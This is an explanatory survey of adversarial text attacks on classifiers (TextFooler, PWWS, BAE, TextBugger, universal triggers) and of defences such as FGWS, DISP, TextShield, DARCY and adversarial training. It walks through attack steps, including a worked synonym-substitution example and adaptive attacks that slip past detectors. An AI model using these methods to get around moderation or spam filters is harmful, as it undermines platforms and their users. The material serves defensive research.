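# Attack-agnostic defences against adversarial text: how they work and where defences fail

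## Text attacks and the aims of a defence

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, such as a film review as positive or negative, an online comment as toxic or harmless, or an email as spam or genuine. Websites use these labels to rank products and moderate discussion, which gives some people a reason to fool the classifier. An adversarial text, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong while its meaning to a human reader stays the same. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. It labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence.

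Researchers first encountered adversarial examples in image classifiers, where an attacker can change pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. In text, every edit is visible, and replacing one word can turn praise into complaint. A definition of an adversarial text therefore has to state which edits leave the text "the same".

### What counts as an adversarial text

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put the definition into two conditions. For a classifier F, an original text X and an altered text X′:

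F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

Sim scores how close the two texts are, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. F is the victim classifier, the model the attacker wants to fool. Attackers normally start from a text that F labels correctly, so any change in the label is an error.

The similarity score stands in for several different requirements, which *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. Spellings like "5umm3r's" break a limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but makes a reader suspect tampering. Some attackers do not have to meet all of these requirements. *How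 do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study of word-based attacks, distinguishes validity (people still assign the correct label) from naturalness (people do not suspect an alteration). Adversarial examples must be valid by definition, but whether they must also be natural depends on who will read them.

In practice, software checks the constraints, often loosely. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether altered passages kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler, introduced by Jin and colleagues, averaged 3.28, and an older attack averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the checks' thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over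 80% to under 20%.

A detector that flags a phrase like "sappy motorbike" may only be detecting bad prose. TFAdjusted, the tightened version of the attack, is a fairer test, and *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its evaluation.

### One attack, step by step

The TextAttack software library describes any attack in terms of four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. Constraints rule out unacceptable alterations. A transformation generates candidate alterations, and a search method determines which candidates to try and in what order.

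TextFooler combines these parts in a black-box attack, where the attacker cannot see inside the classifier but can submit texts and read the label and confidence it returns. Each run of the classifier on one input is called a query. The example below uses the actor review again. Its first and last scores are the real ones above, but the scores in between are invented to show the arithmetic.

1. The program submits the whole review and gets "positive" at 0.99.
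2. It deletes each word in turn and submits what remains. The drop in confidence is the word importance score. If confidence falls to 0.60 without "perfect", that word scores 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39; "performance" might score 0.05 and "actor" 0.02. (Where a deletion alone flips the label, the formula adds the rise in confidence for the new label.) The program leaves out stop words such as "by" and "the", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
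3. Starting with "perfect", it collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together. It keeps those with the same part of speech, then drops any that push the similarity between the new sentence and the old one below the threshold.
4. It submits the review once for each surviving candidate. "Flawless" might leave the label positive at 0.93. "Spotless" flips it to negative, and the attack stops.

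If several candidates had flipped the label, the program would have picked the one that kept the sentence most similar to the original. If none had, it would have kept the candidate that lowered confidence most and moved on to "performance". The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best replacement for each word and never revisits that choice.

Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries to attack a BERT classifier on short film reviews of about 20 words. On longer reviews from IMDB, averaging 215 words, they needed 1,134 queries and cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words.

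An attack that stops at the first label flip often leaves the altered text just across the classifier's decision boundary, where another small change can flip the label back. Many detectors check for this fragility. But an attacker can continue past the first flip, and later sections discuss attacks that do.

### Characters, words and sentences

Character-level attacks misspell words. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built DeepWordBug, which ranks words by importance and then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the top few. Their example changes "heart" to "herat" in "this film has a special place in my heart". A word-based classifier maps every string outside its finite dictionary to a single "unknown" entry, so the typo removes "heart" from the classifier's input, while a person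 can still recognise the word. Spelling checkers catch many such edits.

TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes misspelling with word replacement. For each important word, it builds five variants and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. For "foolish", the variants are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". It succeeded against Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services on every IMDB review the researchers tried.

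Word-level attacks replace whole words with other real words, so a spelling checker can't detect them. Examples include TextFooler and PWWS, which Ren, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database, and orders the replacements by multiplying the original word's importance by the drop in the classifier's confidence that its best synonym causes. In one film review, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the classifier's prediction from 97% positive to 75% negative.

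BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap, or opens a new gap beside the word and fills that. Its output reads more smoothly than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", while BAE changed it to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". But a fluent replacement can still change the meaning. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad". BAE filters candidates by sentence similarity to prevent this, which partly works. Human annotators recovered the correct sentiment for about 85% of its word-replacement texts, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals.

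Sentence-level attacks add a sentence or rewrite an existing one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes a paraphrasing network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen syntactic structure. It might turn "The service never disappoints" into "Never does the service disappoint", which mainly changes the word order and keeps the vocabulary almost the same.

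These attacks are old for the field, but they still supply most of the test data. Wang and Lin (2025) note in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* that the TextAttack library contains only methods from before 2021. Zhu and colleagues tested their 2026 detector on PWWS, BAE, TextFooler and a tightened version of TextFooler.

### Four kinds of defence

Robust training changes the classifier itself. Its classic form, adversarial training, looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even on the worst alteration of each training text:

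min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(F_θ(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and S(x) is the perturbation set, all the altered versions of x that the defender assumes an attacker may produce. Finding the inner maximum takes a lot of computation for text, because words are discrete and there are many combinations to check. Many methods therefore search among word vectors instead of words. Wang and Lin also test methods that skip the inner search and instead discourage extreme confidence during training.

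Certification tries to prove that no member of the perturbation set can change the label of a given input. If it succeeds, the guarantee covers only that set, so it does not extend to attacks that use a synonym missing from the defender's list.

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that labels each input as adversarial or clean before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score crosses a threshold. The operator can then reject the flagged text or pass it to a person for review.

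Rewriting tries to undo the attacker's changes, for example by correcting spelling or replacing rare words with common ones, before the text is classified. A rewriter can also serve as a detector, since a large shift in the classifier's confidence after rewriting suggests an attack. *TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore groups detection and restoration together.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

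Suppose a detector examines 100 adversarial and 100 clean texts, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80 | 20 |
| Clean | 10 | 90 |

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts flagged, 80/100 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts flagged, 10/100 = 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, 80/90) and recall (another name for the true positive rate). Here it is 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 10 + 20), or about 0.84. F1 depends on the ratio of clean to adversarial texts. With the same two rates but 10,000 clean texts instead of 100, the detector would raise 1,000 false alarms and F1 would drop to about 0.14.

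AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two adversarial texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean texts score 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUC is 0.75.

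A detector with a high AUC can still have a worrying false positive rate. Shen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.97 for their detector, TextDefense, on Amazon product reviews, and take this to mean almost no false positives. But at the threshold they chose, the detector flagged 12% of clean texts while catching 96% of adversarial ones. Zhu and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 10%.

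The main measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attacker flips the labels of 720 of those 900, the success rate is 80% and accuracy under attack is 18% (180 of 1,000). The detector from the table would stop 80% of the 720 successful attacks, leaving 144, or 16% of the 900 attempts.

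### Static and adaptive attackers

That 16% holds only for a static attack, which targets the classifier and ignores the defence. An attacker who knows about the detector can instead mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the classifier and its defence together. The attacker changes the goal function so that a candidate must not only get a wrong label but also pass the detector as clean. The same greedy search can pursue this goal by discarding every candidate that the detector flags.

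Most published detection figures come from static attacks. In Zhu and colleagues' threat model, for example, the attacker queries the victim classifier and runs standard attacks on it without taking the detector into account. An attack can also aim to make people stop trusting the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) does this by altering text so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly.

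Shen and colleagues criticise earlier defences for three reasons. The first is that they are weak against adaptive attackers. The second is that each defence suits only one category of attack. For instance, a method that replaces rare words with more common synonyms cannot handle "fo0lish", which has no synonyms. The third is that they require too much computation. For a 150-word review, a detector that deletes each word in turn needs about 150 extra queries, and one that tries ten substitutes for each word needs about 1,500, while the unprotected classifier needs only one query. Shen and colleagues offered TextDefense as an answer to all three criticisms, which are also a fair test for any defence that claims to be general.

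### Three senses of "attack-agnostic"

Authors call a defence attack-agnostic when it needs no knowledge of the attack. The phrase covers three separate claims:

- nobody trained the defence on adversarial examples;
- the defence assumes nothing about the type of alteration, whether misspelling, synonym or paraphrase;
- nobody used adversarial examples to choose its threshold or other settings.

Defences that meet only one or two of these are often called attack-agnostic. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, present their detector as filling a gap for "attack-agnostic detection". GPS measures how far the classifier's internal representation of a text moves when important words are masked, and a small neural network uses the pattern to detect attacks. That network needs labelled adversarial examples for training, which Tuck and Verma list as a limitation. They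 use "attack-agnostic" to mean that a detector trained on one attack also works on others, and it often does. After training on BERT-Attack, a word-level attack akin to BAE, GPS reached an F1 of 0.86 on DeepWordBug's misspellings. When trained on DeepWordBug instead, it reached 0.94 on DeepWordBug but only 0.65 on BERT-Attack.

| Detector | No adversarial training data | No assumed type of alteration | No adversarial examples for tuning |
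|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, by Tuck and Verma | No | Largely, but transfer is uneven | No |
| TextDefense, by Shen and colleagues | Yes | Largely | No |
| RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No, it targets replaced words | Only if the validation set is clean |

TextDefense scores the importance of each word in an incoming text and flags the text if too many words matter. It trains no detector, but its threshold was chosen to give the best F1 on 100 adversarial texts from TextBugger and TextFooler, together with their clean originals. Shen and colleagues report that the choice of attack does not affect the threshold. If that holds for newer attacks, relying on known attacks to set it is a minor lapse.

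RTD-Guard relies on a ready-made model trained to spot tokens (words or pieces of words) that another model had swapped in. It needs no adversarial training data, and Zhu and colleagues credit its steady results to an "attack-agnostic design". But all four attacks in their tests work on whole words, and the method itself depends on some word looking out of place. It therefore has little to detect in a paraphrase where every word fits its context.

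## Defences built for one kind of perturbation

RTD-Guard's dependence on a word that looks out of place is typical of text defences. Many older defences also rely on a single pattern in how attackers alter text. For example, a typo is rarely a real word, and the synonyms attackers choose are often uncommon. Relying on one pattern can make a defence simple and accurate, but only against attacks that follow that pattern.

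### Recognising misspelt words

Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so a natural defence is to restore the spelling before the classifier runs. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) places a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, ignoring their order. It predicts the intended word from this representation and the neighbouring words. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have identical representations, so swapping inner letters has no effect. Dropping, adding or mistyping a letter does change the representation, so Pruthi and colleagues trained the network to recover the original words from randomly corrupted film reviews.

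Pruthi and colleagues designed their defence on the assumption that attackers change only the inner letters of a word. They based this on psychological studies in which people could read jumbled words as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. A spelling like "5ummer" breaks the assumption because it changes the first letter.

The network also has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, and it outputs "unknown" for any word it can't match. Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling these words. Their attacker tried every permitted one-letter edit until the label flipped, which cut an undefended BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

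| Treatment of an unknown word | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Try a second network with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace it with the neutral word "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The most accurate recogniser did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with sensitivity, the number of distinct outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. If 50 misspellings of a word produce 10 different outputs, sensitivity is 20%. Each distinct output gives the attacker another chance to flip the label, and replacing every unknown word with "a" removes many of those chances.

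The recogniser also removes information from clean text. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. Accuracy on paraphrase detection fell from 89% to 84% because it overwrote correctly spelt names.

An alternative, covered in the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), is to train the classifier itself on misspelt text. Pruthi and colleagues tried this and got only 47.0% accuracy under the same attack, barely better than with no defence. The classifier did not generalise to misspellings of words that were new at test time.

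None of this helps against "spotless" in place of "perfect", which even a flawless recogniser would leave alone.

### Learning to undo known attacks

A defender can cover both typos and word swaps by training a model on examples of each. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) does this with DISP, which consists of two BERT models. The first, the discriminator, labels each token as altered or unaltered. The second repairs each flagged token by hiding it and predicting the missing word's vector from the two tokens on each side. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is closest to the prediction. This doesn't have to be the original word, because a near-synonym should be enough for the classifier.

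Zhou and colleagues trained DISP's discriminator on five kinds of alteration. Three insert, delete or swap letters. The other two replace a word, either with a random one or with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. Of the five, the near-neighbour replacement most resembles a TextFooler attack. Because DISP needs adversarial training data, it fails the first test of an attack-agnostic defence. It also detected some alterations much better than others. On short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, its F1 for finding the altered token was 0.93 for inserted letters, 0.73 for random words and 0.51 for near neighbours. On the longer IMDB reviews, its F1 for near neighbours was 0.20.

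The repair step can introduce new errors. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the misspelt word, the only negative one in the sentence, with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive. DISP still raised accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 63.5% to 80.8%. However, the attack was fairly weak, because Zhou and colleagues generated 50 random alterations of each review and kept one that flipped the label, if any did.

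Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, treated repair as a translation problem. Jinfeng Li, the lead author, had also led the work on TextBugger. TextShield protects filters for toxic Chinese text, whose authors evade them by substituting characters that look or sound like the originals. They might replace the character for "gamble" with a similar one that means "block". Li and colleagues generated pairs of altered and original texts and trained a translation network to maximise the probability of the original x given the altered version x′:

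maximise the average of log p(x | x′)

The classifier then receives three descriptions of each character in the translated text: how writers use it, what it looks like (from a 24-by-24-pixel image) and how it sounds. In one example, a comment calling an author an idiot and a novel rubbish scored 98.3% toxic, but an altered version scored 71.3% normal. Translation restored "idiot" but not "rubbish", which raised the score to 74.2% toxic. Adding the descriptions of how the characters look and sound raised it to 98.2%.

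TextShield detected pornographic content with 94.4% accuracy on text that real users had disguised, while its accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than two percentage points. But its translator depends on new alterations resembling the pairs it was trained on, and the extra descriptions depend on the substitute looking or sounding like the original, which a synonym usually doesn't.

Two unrelated defences are called *TextShield*. One, from 2023, detects adversarial sentences from saliency, a measure of how strongly each word affects the classifier's output. The other is based on translation, and Shen and colleagues used it as a baseline when they tested TextDefense.

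### Rare synonyms and merged synonyms

Synonym attacks leave no spelling errors, but they tend to pick uncommon words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this on IMDB reviews in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. The words that the PWWS attack replaced were typically about seven times as common in the training data as their substitutes, even excluding substitutes that never occurred there. The researchers' detector, FGWS, uses this gap by replacing rare words with common synonyms and checking whether the classifier's confidence falls.

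Let X be the incoming text, y the label the classifier gives it, and X′ the text after replacement. FGWS flags X if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

where f(·)_y is the confidence in label y and γ is a threshold. A second threshold, δ, determines which words count as rare.

In an example from Mozes and colleagues, a classifier labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack changed the text to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled negative with 56.3% confidence. The confidences below come from this example, but the word counts and the value of γ are invented.

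1. FGWS looks up each word's frequency in the training data. "Impertinent" occurs three times and "odoriferous" never. Both are below a δ of 20 occurrences, and the other words are above it.
2. For each rare word, it collects synonyms from WordNet and nearby words from a table of word vectors, then picks the most frequent candidate. "Impertinent" becomes "smart" and "odoriferous" becomes "sweet".
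3. It runs the classifier again. Confidence in the original label, "negative", falls from 0.563 to 0.001, a drop of 0.562.
4. The drop exceeds a γ of 0.15, so FGWS flags the text.

Honest reviewers also use rare words. If one writes "impish", FGWS may replace it with "playful", but confidence in "positive" might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97. This drop of 0.02 is below the threshold, so FGWS does not flag the review.

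Suppose the attacker writes "sm4rt" instead, and the classifier again predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.563. The string counts as rare because it never occurs in the training data, but it has no synonyms in WordNet and normally no word vector, so FGWS has no replacement candidates and leaves it in place. X′ is then the same as X, the drop in confidence is 0.563 − 0.563 = 0, and the text passes whatever the threshold.

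Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. They chose δ using adversarial examples from a simple synonym attack, so FGWS needs such examples for tuning but not for training. Against PWWS on IMDB, it caught 76.4% of adversarial texts with 9.3% false positives, compared with 66.2% and 9.4% for DISP. Its lead was smaller on the shorter SST-2 reviews, where both methods caught 57% of adversarial texts from a genetic search attack.

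The researchers leave open whether FGWS would work against synonyms as common as the words they replace. When they restricted the attacks to such synonyms, the attacks succeeded much less often because few candidates remained. This gives FGWS some protection against an attacker who knows about it, but the degree of protection depends on how many common synonyms the attacker can find.

A defender can prevent substitutions from reaching the classifier instead of detecting them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, mapped each cluster of synonyms to a single code and trained the classifier on the codes. If "funny" and "comical" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input.

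The encoding algorithm goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least. For each word that has no code yet, it looks at up to ten synonyms within a fixed distance in a table of word vectors. If any of these already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. Either way, the algorithm then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that lack one.

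Synonyms do not divide neatly into clusters, so some pairs receive different codes. Suppose "funny" is close to "comical", "comical" to "silly", and "silly" to "foolish", but no other pair is close. If "funny" and "foolish" are the most frequent, "comical" takes the code of "funny" and "silly" takes the code of "foolish". An attacker can then still change the model's input by replacing "comical" with "silly". Widening the clusters would prevent this but also merge words with different meanings. Wang and colleagues found that as the distance allowed between synonyms increased, robustness peaked at a middle value and then declined.

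With the defence, a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews kept 89.3% accuracy under each of three synonym attacks, compared with 24.5% to 40.7% without it. Accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.3% to 89.5%. But the attacks took their synonyms from the same word vectors that the defence used to build its clusters, so most substitutions could not change the classifier's input at all. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would handle BAE, which takes replacements from a language model. Misspellings outside the dictionary also have no code in common with the correct word.

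### Planting trapdoors for universal triggers

A universal trigger is a fixed phrase that flips the label of almost any text an attacker adds it to. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, give the example "zoning zoombie this movie is awesome", which a classifier labels negative. To find a trigger, the attacker needs access to the classifier's parameters and runs one search over many texts. The attacker can then reuse the trigger without searching again. Two-word triggers cut the accuracy of one film-review classifier to below 2%.

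The search looks for a phrase S that raises the classifier's confidence in a target label L across many texts with other labels. Le and colleagues' defence, DARCY, plants phrases for this search to find:

1. For each label, DARCY selects one or more trapdoor words. In their illustration, "queen gambit" guards the label "positive".
2. It adds the trapdoor to some negative reviews, labels these copies positive, and trains the classifier on them along with the normal data. "Queen gambit" is now a powerful trigger by design.
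3. It trains a small detector on the output of the classifier's last layer to recognise texts that contain a trapdoor. A simple search for the exact words would not be enough, since the attacker may arrive at a similar phrase instead.

Against an attacker unaware of the trapdoors, DARCY reached an AUC of 0.99 in most cases, with a false positive rate below 1% on average. Le and colleagues then tested stronger attackers. One skipped the 20 best candidates at each step of its search, to avoid suspiciously good triggers. With a BERT classifier and one trapdoor per label, DARCY caught 2% to 51% of these attacks, depending on the dataset. With five trapdoors, it caught 85% to 100%. Another attacker knew that trapdoors existed and trained a copy of the detector to help it avoid detection. Against this attacker, a single trapdoor caught almost nothing, but ten or more caught over 98% of attacks.

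DARCY's detection fell sharply when the attacker had the detector and could search for triggers it missed, however many trapdoors Le and colleagues planted. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presented triggers designed to be indistinguishable to the detector.

DARCY also depends on the attacker searching for one phrase that works on many texts. TextFooler searches separately for each text, trying synonyms of the words in it, so nothing in particular leads it to a trapdoor. Word recognition, in turn, does little against triggers. When Le and colleagues used Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser to detect triggers from the attacker who skipped the top candidates, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58, close to chance.

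### The same defences on other attacks

Shen and colleagues tested more directly how far each defence extends. They ran FGWS, DISP and a version of TextShield against TextBugger and two pure synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. Each defence rewrote the incoming text, and a large change in the classifier's confidence counted as a detection. The figures are AUCs for detecting attacks on a BERT classifier.

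| Dataset | Attack | FGWS | DISP | TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | TextBugger | 0.703 | 0.889 | 0.985 |
| Amazon | TextFooler | 0.831 | 0.850 | 0.954 |
| Amazon | PWWS | 0.829 | 0.838 | 0.849 |
| Yelp | TextBugger | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.976 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 0.775 | 0.798 | 0.959 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 0.889 | 0.802 | 0.898 |
| Twitter | TextBugger | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.846 |
| Twitter | TextFooler | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.824 |
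| Twitter | PWWS | 0.722 | 0.649 | 0.723 |

The Amazon results are consistent with how each defence works. FGWS does worst on TextBugger, whose typos have no synonyms. It still beats chance there, probably because TextBugger also replaces whole words. DISP does best on TextBugger because its discriminator detects misspellings more easily than well-chosen synonyms.

The pattern is less clear on Yelp and Twitter. On Yelp, FGWS is hardly better on TextFooler than on TextBugger, and on Twitter it is better on TextBugger than on either synonym attack. The Twitter result may be partly because the task is to detect abuse. Shen and colleagues found that synonym attacks in this task often replace an abusive word with a harmless one. The comment is then no longer abusive, so the classifier labels it correctly, but the detector is still penalised for missing an attack.

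Training on known attacks gave TextShield a clear lead over other defences against those attacks, but little or no lead against another. Shen and colleagues trained their version on 10,000 adversarial examples that TextBugger and TextFooler generated from Amazon reviews. Against those two attacks, it beat the other defences by about 0.1 on Amazon and by more on Yelp. Against PWWS, which was absent from its training data, it beat the next best defence by about 0.01 on Amazon and Yelp and had no lead on Twitter.

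In further tests on unseen attacks, TextShield scored 0.92 on DeepWordBug's typos and 0.93 on another greedy synonym attack, both of which resemble its training data. It scored about 0.65 on BAE and the similar BERT-Attack.

Shen and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing these defences with their own detector, TextDefense. They also rebuilt TextShield substantially, fine-tuning T5, a general-purpose English language model, to do the translation. The original is a Chinese system that also uses the look and sound of characters. The results are therefore better evidence about translation trained on known attacks than about TextShield as Li and colleagues built it. Shouling Ji co-wrote both the TextShield and TextDefense papers, so the team is less likely to have deliberately treated that baseline unfairly.

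### Stacking specialised defences

Defences that cover different kinds of alteration can be combined, but this does not always improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues ran a spelling checker before DISP, which raised average accuracy under attack from 80.8% to 85.0% on SST-2 but lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 90.9% on IMDB.

The spelling checker was the cause. On IMDB, where reviews average 262 words, it "corrected" about 22 words for every one the attacker had altered. Many of these corrections replaced legitimate words, and DISP then received the damaged text. On short reviews the checker had fewer chances to make mistakes. A defence that works well alone can therefore make the next one worse, so the order of the components matters.

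Detectors that run side by side avoid this problem, but their false alarms add up. Suppose an operator runs three detectors, each with a false positive rate of 10%, and rejects a text if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Out of 10,000 clean texts, the stack would reject about 2,700 instead of 1,000. The false positive rate will be lower if the detectors tend to flag the same clean texts, but it can't fall below 10%. To bring the combined rate back to 10%, each detector's false positive rate would have to be about 3.5%, and each would then miss more attacks. Mozes and colleagues found that with false positive rates of 1% to 5%, FGWS caught between 32% and 67% of adversarial texts on SST-2, depending on the attack and the setting.

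Combining defences also takes more computing time and storage. In Shen and colleagues' measurements, DISP took 0.03 seconds per text, their TextShield 1.9 seconds and FGWS 3.9 seconds, or nearly six seconds for all three. Their version of FGWS also stored a 78-gigabyte table of word similarities. Much of this is due to the implementation, since FGWS needs only one extra run of the classifier, and a faster way of looking up synonyms would reduce the total. Synonym encoding and DARCY both require retraining the classifier, so anyone who rents a classifier from a commercial service cannot use them.

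The attacker's work increases much less than the defender's. In the TextAttack library's four-part scheme, switching from synonyms to typos means changing the transformation, but the goal function and search method can stay the same. TextBugger already uses both kinds of change. Against a stack of defences, an attacker can add more kinds of variant and keep only those that go undetected, though this takes more queries.

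Some variants, such as a typo in the first letter of a word or a synonym as common as the original, fall within a category that the stack supposedly covers but break the assumption behind the defence. Others belong to no category on the defender's list. The paraphrase "Never does the service disappoint" contains no misspelling, rare synonym or planted trigger, so a stack that checks words one at a time has almost nothing to correct.

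## Robust training and certified robustness

Robust training tries to make the classifier itself less fragile, whereas repairing or filtering text leaves it as fragile as before. Certification puts provable limits on how fragile the classifier can be.

### Adversarial training and its search problem

To solve the min-max problem of adversarial training, one must find the version of each training text x, with correct label y, that gives the highest loss L within the perturbation set S(x). If a text has N words and each has M substitutes, S(x) contains (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. A 20-word review with eight substitutes per word has about 10^19. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10^31 for IMDB reviews. These are too many to check, and the search has to start again whenever training changes the parameters.

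Adversarial images are quick to make because the gradient of the loss shows how to shift each pixel to raise the loss. For text, the gradient shows how to shift a word's vector, but the shifted vector rarely belongs to a real word. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the gradient to choose among synonyms. Their attack ran about 20 times faster than earlier ones, which made it practical for training.

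### Training on synonyms

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, replaced the exact inner search with a cheap attack called A2T. Their classifier learns from the original texts and the attack's output A(x) together:

min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, A(x), y) ]

A2T ranks words by importance using a single gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler needs one query per word, and it checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi also generated adversarial examples only once per pass through the training data, and only a fifth as many as there were training examples. Generating more did not reliably improve robustness.

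The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. MR is a dataset of short film reviews.

| Attack | IMDB, before | IMDB, after | MR, before | MR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |

Training on A2T gave some protection against other word-level attacks on long reviews but almost none on short ones. Clean accuracy on IMDB rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5%.

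Testing a retrained classifier on adversarial examples made against the original overstates its robustness. The retrained IMDB classifier correctly labelled 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the original, but new TextFooler attacks on the retrained classifier still succeeded 66% of the time.

Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that takes substitutes from BERT, as BAE does. Clean accuracy on IMDB fell to 93.1%. They suspect that BERT often proposes words that change the meaning, which would teach the classifier to keep a label that is no longer correct.

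*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced DNE, which trains a model on mixtures of synonyms. DNE replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the word and its synonyms, such as 0.7 × "good" + 0.2 × "great" + 0.1 × "decent". The weights are random non-negative numbers that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The possible mixtures fill the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This region is continuous, so a gradient can guide the search for the worst mixture. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) also uses the convex hull, because the hull includes every allowed substitute and as little else as possible.

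An attacker may change "good" to "decent" before a text reaches the classifier. DNE then mixes the synonyms of "decent", some of which are not synonyms of "good", so it also trains on synonyms of synonyms. Without that extension, accuracy on IMDB under a genetic search attack fell by 45 percentage points. At test time, DNE classifies 16 random mixtures of each text and combines the results.

On IMDB reviews, the genetic attack cut the accuracy of an undefended LSTM, an older type of neural network, from 89.8% to 0%. Accuracy under attack was 32.0% with conventional adversarial training and 77.2% with DNE, which scored 88.2% on clean reviews. But DNE uses synonym lists based on those of the genetic attack, so this result is weak evidence that it would work against attackers who use other lists.

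### Training without a synonym list

Wang and Lin argue that defenders should not rely on knowing how an attacker picks synonyms, so their 2025 benchmark covers only training methods that need no synonym list.

Three of these methods, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, shift word vectors in whatever direction raises the loss, up to a set distance. The search is easy because the shifted vectors don't have to match real words. This may also explain the methods' limited success, since an attacker can only use real text.

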